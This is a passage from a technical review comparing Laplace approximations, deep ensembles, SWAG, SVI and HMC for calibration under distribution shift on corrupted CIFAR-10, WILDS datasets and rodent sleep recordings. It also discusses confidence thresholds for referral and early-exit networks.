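| Last-layer Laplace | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.282 | 0.499 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 0.196 | 0.174 | 0.305 |
| Dropout | 0.132 | 0.184 | 0.216 | 0.400 |
| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.179 | 0.250 | 0.388 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.258 | 0.383 |
| HMC | 0 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.508 |

Laplace was hardly closer to HMC than the MAP network was, and at severity 3 the two were still almost equal, at 0.308 and 0.309. On clean images, Laplace was overconfident by 4.0 percentage points and the MAP network by 4.5, so the Gaussian evidently changed little. Daxberger and colleagues had found that diagonal matrices did clearly worse than KFAC, so this is a weak test of the better last-layer versions.

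The NLL columns show why closeness to HMC is a poor target for someone who wants good probabilities. The deep ensemble had the lowest NLL in both conditions, although dropout and SWAG were closer to HMC. On clean images, HMC had a higher NLL than the MAP network, partly because it was underconfident by 7 percentage points. Differences in training also complicate the comparison. The MAP network of Seligmann and colleagues reached 92.5% accuracy on clean images, nine points higher than the ordinary network in the HMC study, so some of its distance from HMC reflects better training.

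The samples also may not represent the posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar et al., 2022) reports that the three chains all predicted the same class for 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Agreement stayed above 94% when a single chain was resampled to imitate three, so chance variation between samples does not explain the disagreement. Each chain had apparently explored a different part of the posterior.

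This weakens the case for using the samples as a reference under corruption, where the chains disagree most. It gives less reason to think that the exact posterior would predict well there, because all three chains pooled together still predicted worse than a single network at high severities, and the argument about free directions applies to the exact posterior without any sampling.

### Laplace over part of the network

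If the exact posterior is not the right target, there is less reason to put a distribution over every weight. Sharma and colleagues point out that a classifier with fixed weights can represent any class probabilities, so random weights are useful only if they improve predictions in practice.

One test used a WideResNet-16-4 on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10, with KFAC, linearisation and the probit formula. Over ten training runs, Laplace over only the input and output layers had slightly lower NLL than Laplace over all layers, and it covered 900 times fewer weights. The difference in NLL was statistically significant. Laplace over a subset of weights chosen by estimated posterior variance did worse than Laplace over the input and output layers, even with a full covariance matrix.

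Sharma and colleagues plot these results relative to all-layer Laplace and include no fitted temperature, so the smaller version may have done better only because it softened the predictions by a better amount. But SWAG showed the same pattern, with consistently lower NLL when fitted to the input layer and first block than when fitted to the whole network.

Their CIFAR-100 test used SVI on a WideResNet-28-10 and clean images only:

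| Layers with a distribution | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Last block and output layer | 79.00% | 0.834 |

A distribution over all the weights made the network worse, while one over the last block and output layer lowered NLL by 0.028. A distribution over the output layer alone, the usual choice for Laplace, was nearly as bad as one over all the weights. SVI learns its distribution during training, so these results may not carry over to a Laplace approximation, which is fitted after training.

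Sharma and colleagues also ran HMC, a better sampling method, on small regression networks, and it did not reverse the pattern. They tested the networks on a range of input values missing from the training data. As they sampled more of the weights, predictions in that range first improved and then got worse.

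## Tests on hospital, satellite and sleep data

Deep ensembles did well on most corrupted benchmark images and kept much of their lead on data from new places, years and laboratories. Last-layer Laplace was less consistent. It did well in one test on such data, made little difference in others, and made networks much less accurate on two image datasets.

### WILDS

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets, released by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, in which the test data come from a different source than the training data. Researchers have tested Laplace on these seven:

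| Dataset | Task | What changes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in tissue images | Hospital | DenseNet-121 |
| FMoW | 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images | Year and region | DenseNet-121 |
| iWildCam | 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs | Camera location | ResNet-50 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments in images of cells | Experimental batch | ResNet-50 |
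| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless online comments | Demographic group mentioned | DistilBERT |
| Amazon | Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewer | DistilBERT |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images | Country | ResNet-18 |

DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model. The PovertyMap task is to predict a number instead of a class, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

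Unlike the shifts in the corruption test, these can change how common each class is. Suppose a blurred photograph fits a deer and an antelope equally well. If deer were nine times as common as antelopes in training, the correct probability for deer is 0.9. At a new camera where antelopes are nine times as common as deer, the correct probability for the same photograph is 0.1. A Laplace approximation gives the same probability in both places because its logit variance depends only on the image and the training data.

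### The 2021 test on five datasets

Daxberger and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on all of these datasets except iWildCam and RxRx1. They used trained networks published by the makers of WILDS, so they only had to fit the Gaussian. They fitted it with KFAC for FMoW and the full curvature matrix for the rest, and averaged over 10,000 samples of the logits. They chose the prior precision by minimising NLL on validation data from the training sources, and fitted the temperature for temperature scaling the same way, so neither method was tuned on shifted data.

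Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP network and competitive with temperature scaling and five-member ensembles, especially on shifted data. The results are shown in charts without printed values. Temperature scaling did about as well with a single temperature for all inputs, so the results give little reason to think that the logit variances identified the shifted cases. The ensembles were unusual because their members were trained with different methods and some were less accurate than the MAP network.

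Camelyon17 is the weakest evidence of the five because, as described earlier, its accuracy gap between hospitals comes largely from outdated batch-normalisation averages.

### The 2023 comparison

Seligmann and colleagues covered six of the datasets, leaving Camelyon17 out of the main comparison. They trained their own networks, starting from pretrained networks with new final layers for the classification tasks. Their Laplace approximation was last-layer KFAC (diagonal for CivilComments) with a prior precision tuned after fitting. They averaged over only ten samples and did not use the probit formula. They could tune settings on shifted validation data where WILDS provides it, but they never tuned on the test data. They did not include temperature scaling.

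The table shows results on shifted test data for three image tasks. SVI is applied only to the last layer here. A negative signed ECE means overconfidence, and the ordinary ECE is within 0.01 of the signed ECE's absolute value.

| Method | iWildCam accuracy | Signed ECE | NLL | FMoW accuracy | Signed ECE | NLL | RxRx1 accuracy | Signed ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 70.8% | −0.140 | 1.514 | 51.8% | −0.353 | 3.503 | 8.3% | −0.262 | 7.197 |
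| Laplace, 10 samples | 69.4% | −0.052 | 1.567 | 37.1% | −0.449 | 5.947 | 1.0% | −0.099 | 15.890 |
| Laplace, 100 samples | – | – | – | 36.9% | −0.449 | 5.953 | 6.1% | −0.028 | 6.909 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | −0.117 | 1.317 | 52.0% | −0.327 | 3.150 | 8.6% | −0.301 | 7.549 |
| SVI | 71.8% | −0.093 | 1.543 | 50.9% | −0.293 | 4.251 | 3.8% | −0.045 | 6.837 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | −0.015 | 1.068 | 56.9% | −0.128 | 2.141 | 12.2% | −0.061 | 5.677 |

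The deep ensemble had the highest accuracy and the lowest NLL on all three datasets, even though its members started from the same pretrained weights and differed at first only in their final layers. Applying Laplace to every member did not improve the ensemble further, and on iWildCam it raised the NLL from 1.068 to 1.197 and made the ensemble underconfident by 4.6 percentage points.

On iWildCam photographs from new cameras, Laplace on a single network cut the MAP network's calibration error by more than half. Its NLL was slightly higher, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. On photographs from familiar cameras, Laplace lowered the NLL from 1.121 to 1.045, but this gain did not carry over to new cameras.

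Averaging over only ten samples may be part of the problem. If the Gaussian is wide, each sampled network can assign nearly all its probability to a different class. If 5% of the sampled networks would predict the true class, the chance that none of ten samples does is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. When none does, the average gives the true class almost no probability, which NLL penalises heavily. With 100 samples, the chance of missing the true class is below 1%. On RxRx1, using 100 samples instead of ten raised accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1% and more than halved the NLL.

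On RxRx1, a baseline that gives all 1,139 treatments the same probability has an NLL of $\log 1139 = 7.04$, which is better than the MAP network's and only 0.13 worse than that of Laplace with 100 samples. Another variational method, iVON, had the lowest ECE on this dataset of any method at its standard settings, 0.009, but its accuracy was 0.3%.

On FMoW, the Laplace approximation's accuracy was about 15 percentage points below the MAP network's with either ten or 100 samples. In the region where accuracy was lowest, 1,000 samples raised it only to 24.3%, compared with 31.0% for the MAP network. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that the approximation itself failed, and they attribute the better results of Daxberger and colleagues on FMoW to the published networks. However, Daxberger and colleagues' 2021 test also differed in using 10,000 samples. Nobody has run both versions on the same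 network, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

On the text datasets, Laplace performed almost the same as the MAP network. For Amazon reviews by new reviewers, the NLL was 0.816 with Laplace and 0.815 without it, and the ECE was 0.067 for both. Ensembles hardly helped either, probably because members that start from the same pretrained weights end up at the same solution. SVI raised accuracy on Amazon from 65.5% to 69.5% but more than doubled the ECE, to 0.154. On PovertyMap, the NLL was 12.6 with Laplace, 11.9 with the MAP network and 6.1 with the ensemble.

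### Whether the rankings carry over

Seligmann and colleagues also ran these methods on corrupted CIFAR-10, so their results show how well that test predicts the others. The table ranks six methods by NLL, where 1 is the best. The CIFAR-10 column uses the highest corruption severity, and the CivilComments column uses the demographic group with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments | Amazon |
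|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dropout | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| MAP network | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| SVI | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The top three methods on CIFAR-10-C were also the top three on iWildCam, FMoW and CivilComments, though in a different order. The ranking changed most on RxRx1, where SWAG fell from first to fifth and SVI rose from last to second. The rank correlation with CIFAR-10-C was 0.94 for CivilComments, 0.77 for iWildCam and FMoW, 0.31 for Amazon and −0.20 for RxRx1. Some of these ranks are based on tiny differences, such as the 0.001 between Laplace and the MAP network on Amazon.

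In the test on corrupted images, there was no sign that Laplace could do harm. It had the same accuracy as the MAP network and a slightly lower NLL, 1.430 against 1.494 at the highest severity. The comparison with that test is not exact, because the CIFAR-10 version of Laplace used a diagonal matrix and 50 samples on a network trained from scratch. A user could have caught the failure on RxRx1 without any shifted data, since accuracy on familiar batches dropped from 10.5% to 1.2% with ten samples.

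### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (October 2026) tested last-layer Laplace on a medical research task, classifying sleep in mice and rats. The results are therefore not evidence about patients. Electrodes record the electrical activity of the animals' brains and muscles for 24 hours, and a network labels every four seconds as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

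The training set had 169 recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, with about 3.5 million labels. The test data included 36 recordings from the same source and five shifted groups. The shifted groups contained 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy and 22 recordings from three other laboratories, including some of mutant mice and some of rats. They often differed from the training set in several ways at once, such as the laboratory, the species and the position of an electrode.

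The comparison used U-Sleep, a fully convolutional network, and CNN-GRU, which passes convolutional features to a recurrent layer that carries information from one window to the next. Single-network methods ran with five random seeds, and ensembles had ten members. The shifted results are averages over the five groups.

| Method | U-Sleep NLL, familiar | NLL, shifted | Accuracy, shifted | CNN-GRU NLL, familiar | NLL, shifted | Accuracy, shifted |
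|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 84.6% | 0.161 | 0.423 | 86.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 84.6% | 0.157 | 0.396 | 86.4% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 84.6% | 0.161 | 0.423 | 86.4% |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 86.7% | 0.137 | 0.361 | 86.8% |
| SVI | 0.213 | 0.415 | 85.1% | 0.172 | 0.390 | 87.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 89.0% | 0.141 | 0.347 | 88.0% |

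The reported results for Laplace and the MAP network were identical. The ensemble had the lowest NLL on shifted data for both networks, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, as it did on the WILDS image tasks. It also had the lowest ECE on shifted data among these methods, 0.047 for U-Sleep and 0.066 for CNN-GRU, compared with 0.077 and 0.071 for the MAP network.

On shifted data, temperature scaling closed only 12% of the NLL gap between the MAP network and the ensemble for U-Sleep and 36% for CNN-GRU, compared with 80% in David's test on CIFAR-100-C. The sleep networks already had an ECE below 0.02 on familiar recordings, so fitting a temperature to those recordings changed little. The ensemble was also more accurate, which explains part of its lower NLL.

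### Why the Gaussian was so narrow

Laplace probably changed nothing because its Gaussian was extremely narrow. The study kept the prior precision from training and did not tune it for Laplace, although it did tune a setting for most of the other methods. The penalty on the weights was $0.001/2$ times their squared length for CNN-GRU, added to the average loss over 3.54 million labels. Laplace uses the total loss, so the prior precision is

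$$\lambda = 3{,}540{,}000 \times 0.001 \approx 3{,}540$$

and no weight can have a variance above $1/3{,}540 = 0.00028$. Suppose the last layer receives 128 features between −1 and 1. Even if the training data did not constrain the last layer at all, the variance of a logit from these weights would be at most $128 \times 0.00028 = 0.036$. The probit formula would then divide the logits by 1.007. For U-Sleep, the prior was three times as strong.

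This result therefore mainly reflects an untuned prior precision. Tuning it on familiar recordings would have widened the Gaussian, but perhaps not by much, since predictions on those recordings needed little reduction in confidence.

With this kind of training, the Gaussian shrinks in every direction as the dataset grows. In a direction where each label contributes a curvature of $g$, the variance after $N$ labels is $1/(Ng + \lambda)$. If $\lambda$ stays at 1 and $g$ is 0.001, going from 1,000 to 100,000 labels cuts the variance from 0.5 to 0.0099, while a direction with no curvature keeps a variance of 1. But if the penalty on the average loss stays fixed, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $N$, so the same increase in labels also cuts the variance in the direction with no curvature by a factor of 100. More recordings of ordinary mice would then reduce the stated uncertainty about rats,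 even where they contain no information about rats.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how uncertainty changes with the size of the dataset, $N$, and of the network. In simple models whose weights the data can determine, epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to $1/N$. This isn't guaranteed for networks with more weights than the data can determine, but they found regular scaling trends in vision and language experiments, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They conclude that even large datasets usually leave epistemic uncertainty too large to ignore. A Laplace posterior with almost no spread, as in the sleep study, is therefore weak evidence that no uncertainty about the weights remains.

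### Accepting some predictions and referring the rest

A deployed classifier can use its uncertainty by accepting predictions above a confidence threshold and sending the rest to a person. If a wrong prediction costs $C$ and a review costs $R$, accepting a prediction with a probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,C < R, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

If the loss from an error equals that of 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. If predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ reviews, compared with one for reviewing it.

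Another option is to choose the threshold using labelled validation data. This works even if the network is miscalibrated, as long as new data resemble the validation data. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 accepts 700 of 1,000 clear photographs and 35 of those are wrong, an error rate of 5%. In fog, the same threshold might accept 500 of 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are wrong. The error rate among accepted predictions rises to 20%, and reviewers have 500 rejected photographs to check instead of 300.

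Confidence fell too little in the WILDS tests. Between familiar and new cameras on iWildCam, the MAP network's average confidence fell from 92% to 85%, while its accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. A confidence threshold can also fail for one group while the overall figures look good. On CivilComments, the MAP network had an accuracy of 91.6% and an ECE of 0.012 over all comments, but for the demographic group it handled worst, its accuracy was 42% and its average confidence was 77%.

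The sleep-scoring study measured how well each method ranks predictions for referral. It rejected the most uncertain windows first, calculated the error rate among the rest, and averaged that rate over every possible share of windows kept. For U-Sleep on shifted recordings, the average was 0.054 for the MAP network, temperature scaling and Laplace, and 0.027 for the deep ensemble. Random rejection would have given 0.152. For CNN-GRU, the average was 0.055 for the MAP network and Laplace, and 0.036 for the ensemble. A user who always refers a fixed share of cases would therefore gain from an ensemble but not from this version of Laplace.

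The study also separated epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty and tested how well each distinguished shifted recordings from familiar ones. Epistemic uncertainty did better on CNN-GRU, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.75 for total uncertainty, but worse on U-Sleep, with 0.69 compared with 0.72. The error ranges overlap in both cases, so this is only a hint that the variance across Laplace samples responds to shift.

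Referral would also miss some bad data. On average, U-Sleep's predictions were more certain for windows that human scorers had marked as containing artifacts, such as electrical interference, than for clean ones. Its AUROC for detecting the marked windows was 0.44, worse than chance. The sampling method SGLD raised this to 0.66.

### Deciding when to stop computing

Early-exit networks save computation by placing classifiers at several depths and stopping at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. The later layers take the place of the human reviewer. If the first exit takes 20% of the full computation, 60% of images stop there and the rest go through the whole network, the average image takes $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 52\%$ of the full computation. An overconfident first exit would stop too often, which would save more computation but cause more errors.

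In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2024) applied last-layer Laplace at the exits so that the decision to stop would account for uncertainty about the weights. They report better accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object photographs. Laplace suits this use because it adds little computation, whereas an ensemble would cancel the computation saved by stopping early.

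A shift can change the amount of computation used as well as the accuracy. If fog lowered the share of images that stop at the first exit from 60% to 30%, the average computation per image would rise from 52% to 76% of the full amount. The operator would notice this increase without any labels, but would not learn from it how many of the early answers were wrong.

### Calibration without labels

Measuring a network's calibration in use requires true labels as well as predictions. Suppose a network makes predictions for 1,000 new photographs, each with a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is 0 if 800 predictions are right and 0.20 if 600 are right, but the photographs and probabilities could be identical in both cases. A drop in average confidence may indicate that the data have changed, but it is not enough to determine how far accuracy has fallen.

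Referral produces labels only for cases in which the network's prediction was uncertain. The errors that matter most are among the accepted predictions, which nobody checks. An operator therefore also needs people to label a random sample of accepted predictions. With 400 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400} = 0.02$, small enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points but not one of two. Each new hospital, camera or laboratory needs its own sample, because an average over all of them can hide a failure at one.
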